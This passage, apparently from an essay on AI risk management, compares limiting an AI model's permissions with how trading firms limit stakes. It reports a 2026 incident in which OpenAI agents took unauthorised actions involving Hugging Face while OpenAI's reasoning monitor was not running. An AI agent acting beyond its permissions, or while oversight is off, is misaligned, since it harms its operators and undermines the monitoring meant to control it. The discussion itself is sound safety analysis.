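Limiting the stakes is harder with a language model than with a trading system. A developer can give a model few permissions at first, much as Man AHL started with a small stake. But a profit elsewhere doesn't undo a leaked password or a deleted database, and one fault can appear in every copy of the model at once, as it did in crowded funds. The safeguards also have to be switched on. In a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI concluded its monitoring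 of written reasoning would probably have caught them, but the monitoring hadn't been running at the time.
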